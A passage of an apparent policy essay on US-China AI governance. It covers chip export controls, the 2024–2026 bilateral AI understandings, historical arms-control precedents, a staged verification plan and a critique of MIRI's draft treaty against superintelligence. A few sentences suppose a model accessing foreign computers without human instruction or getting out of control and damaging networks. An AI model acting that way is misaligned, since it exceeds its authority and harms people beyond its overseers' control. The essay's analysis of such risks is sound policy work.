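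China, however, refused most of the chips. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first shipments came only in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, roughly 60,000 chips at the earlier price of $40,000 each, and then stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026, from Reuters) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

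In the same week Washington tightened the rules on chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, and a legal gap had left some doubt about whether licence rules applied to them abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May confirming that they did. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that a new rule of 16 November makes data centres, chip factories and exporters check who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the commerce secretary considers a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) describes the aim as stopping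 Chinese companies from gaining access to American chips through overseas data centres.

None of this bargaining was about AI safety. The United States has loosened and tightened the supply of chips several times without asking for a limit on AI in return. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Before the November summit, officials said Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi, as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

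### How long the leverage lasts

China's own chip supply is growing. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales for AI servers. Washington and Beijing were both keeping Nvidia's chips out, so these figures overstate China's independence and don't show that domestic chips match Nvidia's. Huawei's next AI chip, due on sale in 2027, still trails Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

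Foreign lithography machines will probably take China the longest to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. Until then, China can make advanced chips with older machines, at higher cost and with more waste.

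A reasonable guess is that withholding finished chips will remain a serious threat to China for two to four years, and withholding chipmaking machines for somewhat longer. In the example above, if inspectors catch six breaches in ten, the club no longer deters cheating once a state that cheats can get about 29 per cent of the club's benefit elsewhere. China may already be past that point for running models that answer users' queries, though probably not for training the largest models.

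MIRI is less worried about states outside the coalition. It expects their chips to wear out and thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, that state might need much less time, although it would have to rely on ideas that others publish.

China also has leverage. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. It borrowed the method from American rules on foreign-made goods. China paused the measure under the trade truce, but any club that excludes China has to expect it to reinstate the measure.

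### A club against China or a club that includes it

A club against China would be easier to start because its core members already coordinate their export controls and China wouldn't have to sign. Supporters can fairly argue that without the controls, China would have more computing power and possibly better models than the United States. If the club's members keep a lead, they also have some time to slow down for safety without being overtaken.

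But CSIS puts the American lead in frontier models at months, after four years of controls, so a pause could last only months before the United States lost that lead. A club of this kind also would not limit what its own members build. CoCom restricted sales to the East but not the West's own arsenals, and an AI version would leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic free to race. It would offer China neither membership nor benefits that could be withdrawn, so it could not bring China into an agreement or keep it there.

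MIRI argues for a coalition founded jointly by the United States and China. If both countries and their close allies joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. China's membership would also remove the main alternative supplier. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, so a country that the United States refused to supply could otherwise turn to China, as Pakistan did for reactors.

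Including China creates two problems. A member with a veto can block the club's decisions, as Russia did in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The benefit may also be impossible to take back. If China received 100,000 chips a month for a year and then broke the agreement, expelling it would stop future shipments, but it would still have 1.2 million chips with years of use left in them.

Drafters can reduce both. The allies could keep their existing controls in national law and ease them by licence, in steps, as China opened sites to inspection. They could then restore the controls without a vote in the club. They could also provide much of the benefit as rented computing in data centres outside China, where the owners can cut off access within hours. Beijing would object, correctly, that this leaves foreigners in control of its access, and it might ask for a comparable hold over the United States,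 such as monthly deliveries of rare earths that it could stop.

Even in a club that included both, the United States and China could not realistically expel each other, because if either left, the club would lose its leverage over outsiders and the limits would probably collapse. The agreement between those two would have to rest on reciprocity, inspection and deposits of the kind described earlier. The club would serve to stop third countries from undercutting them, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for the superpowers. A club that includes China seems the better aim, with the allied controls kept as the fallback if talks fail.

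Russia is an easier case. It makes no advanced AI chips, and Western sanctions already cut it off from most of them, so access to computing power would be a strong inducement to join. But the inducement works only if China belongs to the club and applies its rules, since otherwise Russia can buy from China.

### Do controls defeat their own purpose?

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they deprive American companies of a huge market and speed up China's efforts to supply itself. The controls could also pose a problem for treaty designers, because a government that has lost access to foreign chips has reason to suspect that inspectors are looking for more things to cut off. Beijing's questions to Nvidia about back doors show that this suspicion already extends to the hardware.

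Huang's argument is partly right. Before 2022 Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers whose purchases funded better products. But China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and adopted ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the AI controls. The H200 episode also suggests that lifting the controls would not reverse this policy, since Beijing restricted imports when Washington offered to sell. Huang's side can answer that Beijing refused because it had learned not to depend on American supply. Both explanations fit the facts, and under either one China will keep building its own supply whatever Washington does next, so Washington has more leverage in a bargain now than it will have in three years.

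The distrust of inspection may be easier to fix. The treaty could forbid members from using inspectors' findings to impose export controls on anything the treaty permits, and could let China help design the inspection equipment. Washington would have to accept that it might learn of a legal Chinese chip factory and be unable to use that knowledge for export controls. Congress would resist this concession.

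### What to offer everyone else

Most countries make no part of an AI chip and train no frontier models, but they matter because they host data centres and a company could move a forbidden project to one of them. MIRI proposes giving members technical help and access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses, with richer members paying a share of the costs. Non-members would lose access to chips and could not sell AI services to members.

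The penalties in that package are clearer than the benefits, which still need to be quantified. Suppose the founders set aside 100,000 chips, 1 per cent of a world stock of 10 million, for members outside the supply chain. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $4 billion, or about $1 billion a year over a four-year life, plus perhaps $100 million a year for electricity. The states and companies concerned could afford that. But someone who misused the pool could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so the members should host it in inspected data centres and hand out computing time instead of chips.

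The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries funding and extra time to comply, which helped bring in China and India. An AI club could do the same by paying for national regulators and giving small states longer to register their chips. It should also copy the protocol's rule allowing trade with non-members that meet its limits, so that a country with a political objection to joining can still trade if it lets inspectors check its compliance.

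Countries under suspicion need a way to get restrictions lifted. The Financial Action Task Force gives each listed country a written plan and removes the country from the list once it completes the plan. Malaysia and the other four countries in the November rule would have more reason to cooperate if they knew which checks on customers and re-exports would end the licence requirement. Without that, Malaysian data-centre owners have some reason to consider buying from Huawei.

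Finally, the club can offer smaller members a say in how it works. The 2025 framework limited how many chips more than a hundred countries could have, without consulting them. In the scheme described earlier, experts from third countries would report the facts in a dispute between the United States and China, and small members could choose some of those experts. The nuclear powers made a similar bargain in 1968, promising help with civilian technology and progress on disarmament to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and many of those states have complained ever since that the powers have not kept their promises. An AI club that limits only its smaller members would draw the same complaint much faster, so its founders would have to accept inspection of their own data centres first.

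## Starting from what the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have published a sentence about nuclear weapons, started a series of talks and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. The evidence for a further understanding, on military decisions, is mainly one American official's account. The two countries have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or to limit AI development.

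| Date and place | Promise | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| May 2026, Beijing | The two governments will hold talks on AI | China; AI is missing from the White House's list of results |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | The US treasury secretary, in a television interview |

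### How firm each promise is

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear statement on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge, and American officials had urged China and Russia to match it. The statement covers the order to launch but not AI that analyses radar and satellite data for the person giving the order, who may have only minutes to decide and little choice but to rely on its analysis.

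After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covered aircraft, beef and rare earths. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A tariff dispute that halts the trade talks might therefore halt the AI talks too.

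The September agreement is the firmest of the three made in 2026. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same two items but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and presented the term as agreed. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the Chinese list kept "AI". The difference would matter in a treaty, because a channel limited to superintelligence as researchers usually define it would cover no system now in use.

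Neither government has defined an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and nobody has explained what notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the November exchange.

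Bessent is also the source for the understanding on military decisions. On 20 November, a day after Trump and Xi met, he described it to CNBC in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Warships of both navies carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would forbid this automatic fire, while the second would probably change little that either military does today.

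China's account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general remark that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. Neither government has announced a way to check any of the four promises. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

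### What communication has changed before

Rivals have often begun with communication because it requires little of either side. The best-known success is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other so closely that Soviet ships scraped the US destroyer Walker on two successive days in 1967. Under the agreement, captains had to stay clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. The governments had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers of the two navies also met privately every year to review recent incidents.

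The US Navy reported far fewer serious incidents afterwards, and the yearly reviews largely continued through the tense early 1980s. The agreement didn't slow the growth of either fleet or settle legal disputes. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement passes the four tests for a rule that states can keep without a judge. A captain sees a breach at once, the breach endangers the captain's own ship, that ship can respond in kind, and a near miss causes no damage to undo. An AI incident is harder to handle this way because the victim may not know who or what caused it.

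In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff work around the clock and exchange written notices in set formats, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call. The centres became busy because treaties required notices. They carried the missile-launch announcements agreed in 1988 and later the thousands of notifications exchanged each year under New START. A channel for AI incidents could go unused for years if no rule requires countries to use it.

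The closest precedent for the AI channel is a link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia added to the centres in 2013. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering with the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. The link gave the United States no new way to put pressure on Russia.

A notice can also fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea. An AI channel therefore has to reach the people who monitor networks and power grids as well as a foreign ministry.

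China has left American calls unanswered or suspended talks during several disputes with the United States. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, on the day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

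There seem to be two reasons why Chinese officials don't respond during a crisis. Those below the top often lack the authority to speak until the leadership settles on a position, which takes longer than a crisis allows. Beijing has also argued that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast, so it withholds contact to show displeasure. The second reason applies less to AI, since an American company's model could get out of control and damage Chinese networks without either government wanting it.

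Rules have done little to restrain the American and Chinese militaries without a working relationship between the two countries. The militaries agreed on safety rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The intercepts fell sharply after Xi and Biden met that November, which suggests that the leaders' decision mattered more than the written rules.

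Contact between the two militaries has improved. In September 2026 both governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communication (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two militaries held their fourth meeting on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). Two weeks later, officers in Shanghai reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026). None of this shows what would happen to the channels during a crisis over Taiwan.

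### A sequence with a test at each stage

The present agreements could lead to limits in five stages. Each stage below has an entry test that the two governments should pass before its promises take effect.

| Stage | What the two sides do | Entry test |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Report AI incidents and large training runs | Both publish the same definitions, and each answers unannounced test messages within an hour |
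| Shared testing methods | Compare how they test models for dangerous abilities | Each has given a useful answer to at least one real question about an incident |
| Joint trials of verification | Try out power meters, network recorders and re-checks at a data centre without secrets | Both teams test the same public model and get matching results |
| Declared sites | List large data centres and admit inspectors | The trials catch most hidden training runs and rarely accuse honest operators |
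| Limits | Cap or delay some training | Four quarters of inspections leave no unexplained gap, and chip suppliers agree to act on a finding |

Incident notices should be triggered by events that both sides can recognise. Candidates include "a model gained access to a computer in the other country without a human instruction to do so" and the theft of a leading model's weights. Test messages would show whether the channel works. If one side answers 52 weekly messages in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 6 per cent of messages under the same conditions. China's record suggests that conditions matter more than the average response rate, so the test should count only if it includes a period when the two governments were openly disputing something else.

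**Shared testing methods.** The two sides could share testing procedures and scoring rules while keeping the most sensitive questions to themselves. Some test material is dangerous, such as questions that reveal whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities can also help a rival improve its own models. Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models, so American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on the same model without either government handing over secrets.

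**Joint trials.** Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but for years American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In August and September 1988 each side used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The results helped negotiators write new inspection rules, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

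The AI trials would need a target detection rate. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in each quarter of compliance, the impatient state in the earlier example complies only if the chance of detecting a violation is at least about 36 per cent a quarter. Suppose a team of engineers tries to hide ten training runs from inspectors. If the inspectors find seven, they can be 95 per cent confident that their method detects more than 36 per cent of the runs that team hides, although a government might hide its runs more skilfully.

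False alarms are harder to measure. Showing with the same confidence that they occur in fewer than 2 per cent of honest quarters takes about 150 consecutive honest quarters without one. It would take three sites more than twelve years to record that many, and 30 sites a little over one year. A treaty would therefore probably begin before anyone knew its false-alarm rate, which is another reason to keep the first penalties small.

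**Declared sites and limits.** These stages require the most from both governments, and a deliberate delay in any earlier stage would postpone them. If each stage took a year and the notices began in 2027, limits would start in 2031, long after some forecasters expect AI to be doing most AI research. Each promise should therefore take effect only when its entry tests are met, but engineers should be free to prepare later stages before then. If work on the first three stages overlapped in 2027, limits could start in 2029. Even that may be too late for people who expect a decisive lead to emerge in 2027.

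Private groups could start sooner than governments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, two years before the governments ran their joint experiment. Companies and universities that already test AI verification equipment could similarly invite Chinese engineers, if export-control officials allowed it.

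### Modest talks or work on pacing

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 for limiting the talks to a modest exchange of practice. The Carnegie Endowment preferred that each government take parallel steps at home without a joint commitment. The Trump administration is closer to these positions than to any plan for limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

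There is a good case for starting with a modest agreement. Governments will sign one now, and a limit that nobody can check would invite accusations that might end the talks. Parallel steps without a treaty have also worked. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev made matching promises eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons. But both wanted to be rid of them, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and nobody inspected the results. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

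Testing models before release fits the 1991 pattern, since each government wants its own companies to do it. Slowing AI research does not, because a country that slows alone may lose its lead. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes American laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. He opposes a general pause. The Center for American Progress goes beyond domestic law and wants the two countries to slow down together.

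By a rough calculation, waiting could use up much of the American lead within a year if China does not join. If a company made two much stronger models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to four to six months of delay, and CSIS puts the lead at months. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company could continue other work while it waits and China may rely partly on American advances. But a member of Congress who hears these numbers will ask what China is doing, and without verification no official could answer with confidence.

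David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company would gain from a waiting period that slowed the companies behind it. There would be less reason for suspicion if the government set the waiting period and an independent evaluator decided which models triggered it.

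The two camps could agree on notices and shared testing, but they differ on whether to develop and try out verification tools before governments want limits. The supporters of pacing have the better argument. Joint trials commit neither government to a limit, and without tested equipment, neither would have a safe way to slow down if they later became frightened. Modest talks seem right for the governments to promise in 2027, but too modest as a plan for their engineers.

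### Ratification and changes of government

The 2024 statement and the 2026 understandings are not treaties, so a new president can abandon them without notice. Informal texts suit the early stages because officials can revise them quickly and the US Senate doesn't have to vote. Limits would need something stronger. A 1961 American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether a cap on commercial training counts is debatable, but Congress would have to pass a law anyway to bind companies.

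A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US senators present, or 67 if all attend. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 with 48 votes in favour. Congress can instead approve an agreement by an ordinary act, which needs a majority in both houses, though the Senate usually requires 60 votes to end debate. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles this way, and this route seems more realistic for AI.

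Ratification doesn't prevent a president from leaving a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end treaties. Presidents have since withdrawn from the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote. Those treaties still lasted about thirty years each, while Trump abandoned the informal 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three. Ratification may not fully explain the difference, because presidents tend to seek it for agreements that already have wide support.

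China's legislature would approve whatever the leadership had decided, so ratification there would be weak evidence that the promise will last. The United States would have to rely more on what China stood to lose, such as a deposit or access to rented computing. China's uncertainty would be whether the new American president taking office in January 2029 would keep an agreement made in 2027. Both governments would be safer if inspections and benefits were already under way by then.

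### Updating the limits and leaving

A fixed limit on training compute becomes ineffective within a few years as algorithms improve, so the parties need a way to change it without ratifying a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol allows its parties to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a large majority vote, and the change binds all of them six months later. Adding a new chemical requires ratification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can recommend a technical change to an annex, which takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. The parties used this route to add the Novichok nerve agents, and the additions took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the poisoning in Salisbury, England.

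Two years is too slow for AI, and if either party could object, the one that gains from a loose limit could keep it. Negotiators could write into the treaty a schedule that lowers the threshold every quarter unless both countries agree to stop it. If they expected training efficiency to improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 6.4 × 10^25 after one quarter. A panel could correct the rate once a year within a range set in the treaty, such as threefold to sixfold.

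American law makes it important to settle the formula in advance. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties after ratification were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. Congress should therefore approve the schedule, including the range for corrections, so that later changes carry out a law it has already passed.

Review dates should let the parties change the agreement without ending it. New START had a fixed term with one possible extension, and it expired with nothing to replace it. A fixed end date also weakens an agreement, as the short extension weakened the trade truce, because a state has little to lose by cheating near the end. If the other side expects this, it has less reason to comply even before then. An agreement of unlimited duration with a yearly review avoids this problem, although governments may want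 a five-year trial term first.

Withdrawing from an agreement should take long enough for the other side to prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and a departing state must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state that stays within the limits during a three-month notice period and then starts a 90-day training run would finish about six months after its announcement. Six months' notice would give the others about nine months to prepare, if inspections continued until the notice period ended. A much longer notice period might lead a government in a hurry to cheat instead of waiting.

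North Korea exposed a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice rule. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the announcement in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in January 2003 declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw. It should also keep accusations against a state open after the state leaves, so that a government cannot end an investigation by withdrawing.

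## Testing a full draft treaty against the record

Many people have proposed limits on AI training, but few have written them out as a treaty. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published one with fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It lists the historical precedent for each article, which makes it fairly easy to compare the text with what happened under earlier treaties.

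They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this justifies a halt, for decades if necessary. The draft is still useful to readers who doubt this, because a milder limit would need many of the same mechanisms.

| Article | Main content |
|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No party builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so. Parties help, or at least do not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop non-members |
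| II. Definitions | Sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 for further training of old ones, and monitoring at 10^22. A "covered chip cluster" exceeds 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| III. Institutions | The United States and China form an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work |
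| IV. Training | Developers report monitored runs in advance, with code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| V. Existing chips | Governments move all covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of transfers |
| VI. New chips | The Technical Body tracks chips from the factory onwards and normally refuses sales to non-members |
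| VII. Use of chips | Inspectors, cameras, meters and re-runs check the work. Owners switch off chips that nobody can verify |
| VIII. Research | Parties ban or control research that makes general AI more capable, cheaper to train or harder to monitor |
| IX. Checks on research | Officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations |
| X. Information | Parties share intelligence, give whistleblowers asylum and accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year each |
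| XI. Disputes | The accused acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains within five days. The Council can then judge |
| XII. Protective Actions | Parties may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force against anyone developing superintelligence |
| XIII. Reviews | The Technical Body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need to change |
| XIV. Revision | The Council amends the text by consensus and holds a review conference every three years |
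| XV. Leaving | The agreement has no end date. A party may leave after 12 months' notice, but must give up its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment |

### Whether the limits cover the danger

The training cap is below the amount of compute developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The closest precedent for such a cap is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Its limits held for more than a decade, but the navies kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers it did not restrict, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

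The AI equivalent of the cruiser is the model that already exists. Companies could go on using every model trained before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They also wrote that an AI able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on its use as well as on training, and that these would be more invasive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that companies have now reached this point. The draft therefore needs a rule on using models for AI research, which is among the hardest things to check. Scher has acknowledged the difficulty of telling benign from dangerous activity in a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

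Better algorithms are a second problem for the threshold, which MIRI openly calls a gamble. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumed that the agreement would take effect one to two years later. It cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, but noted that newer data looked faster. A month later, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match abilities other models already have might fall 60-fold a year. After two years at the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run of 9 × 10^24. At the 60-fold rate, it would match one of 3.6 × 10^27, which is more than anyone had used on a model in 2025.

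Articles VIII and IX are meant to stop this progress. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for governments to follow many of them. One of their precedents is the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work and operated in Russia from 1994 until Moscow withdrew in 2015. Their other main precedent, the American rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, is weaker, because in 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The number of researchers is also a poorer measure of research capacity now that AI agents do a growing share of the work.

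On paper, both countries accept the same limits, though the United States gives up a lead. The response to a breach is weak because a government that shares the fears behind the draft cannot credibly threaten to answer a rival's forbidden training run with one of its own, so deterrence depends mostly on Article XII.

### Finding the small clusters

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring level and two years to reach the cap. One hidden cluster of that size is therefore no great threat, but hundreds working together would be. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On the assumptions used earlier, a run at the cap needs about 320 H100s for 90 days, and a cluster of that size might not be found. The researchers also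 think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

A researcher on the same team later found a gap in the draft. It already banned linking many small clusters to train one model, but the owner of any one cluster could deny doing so. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a fix that also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. This nearly doubles the cost of secretly linking clusters and requires five times as many sites, so more people would have to keep the secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines the same weakness in compute rules generally. *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for treaties and off-switches, discusses whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to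 police. For this draft, that point may well be above its own cap.

A simpler fault is that the treaty's deadlines conflict. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix on locating chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so a government that followed the appendix's timetable would be in breach of Article V from day 121.

Something similar happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set a ten-year deadline for destroying stockpiles. Russia and the United States both missed that deadline and its extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other parties tolerated the delay because both countries had declared their stocks and let inspectors watch the destruction. They might be less patient with AI, so the treaty should adopt the appendix's dates: clusters above 10,000 chips on the first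 day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Scher and colleagues consider a staged schedule and rightly warn that it gives a cheat longer to hide chips, but a deadline that nobody can meet gives every party an excuse for not complying.

### A council with two members

No clause in the draft sends a dispute to a court, which would suit Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues borrowed the dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its option of going to the International Court of Justice.

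However, the text assumes a neutral body. Article XI lets the Executive Council determine whether a party has broken the agreement, and MIRI's summary describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The Council consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so in any dispute between them, the accused could block the finding. It could also object to individual inspectors or block the inspection itself, since Article X requires the Council's approval. MIRI has since described inspections by either country, on suspicion or at random, as a safeguard against scattered training, but under Article X neither country can order a challenge inspection alone.

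Article X is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits the Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. It more closely resembles the consultative commissions of the Cold War treaties. Those commissions worked slowly in the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile.

Article IV uses the same veto much better. A training run in the monitored range needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so if they disagree, the run doesn't start. The veto is safe here because deadlock leads to restraint, whereas a veto is dangerous when deadlock prevents an inspection.

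The Council could be effective against countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed that a third country was cheating, they could act within days, much as the Security Council did against Iraq in 1991. Russia would have reason to dislike this arrangement, because at the start it would have to accept inspections ordered by two governments that it could not outvote. The draft leaves open which countries might join the Council later.

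### Speed and the risk of war

Article XI sets short deadlines, including 24 hours for the host to open a site once the Council calls an inspection, but it sets none for the Council. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the cap in 1.2 days and 100,000 in under three hours. A large declared data centre could therefore cross the cap before its government had to acknowledge a complaint. Only the constant monitoring under Article VII could catch the run in progress, and either Council member could veto the Technical Body's order to stop it.

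As a last resort, Article XII allows a party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. The party should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, must keep the action proportionate, and must publicly state what would end it. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could block a finding against itself.

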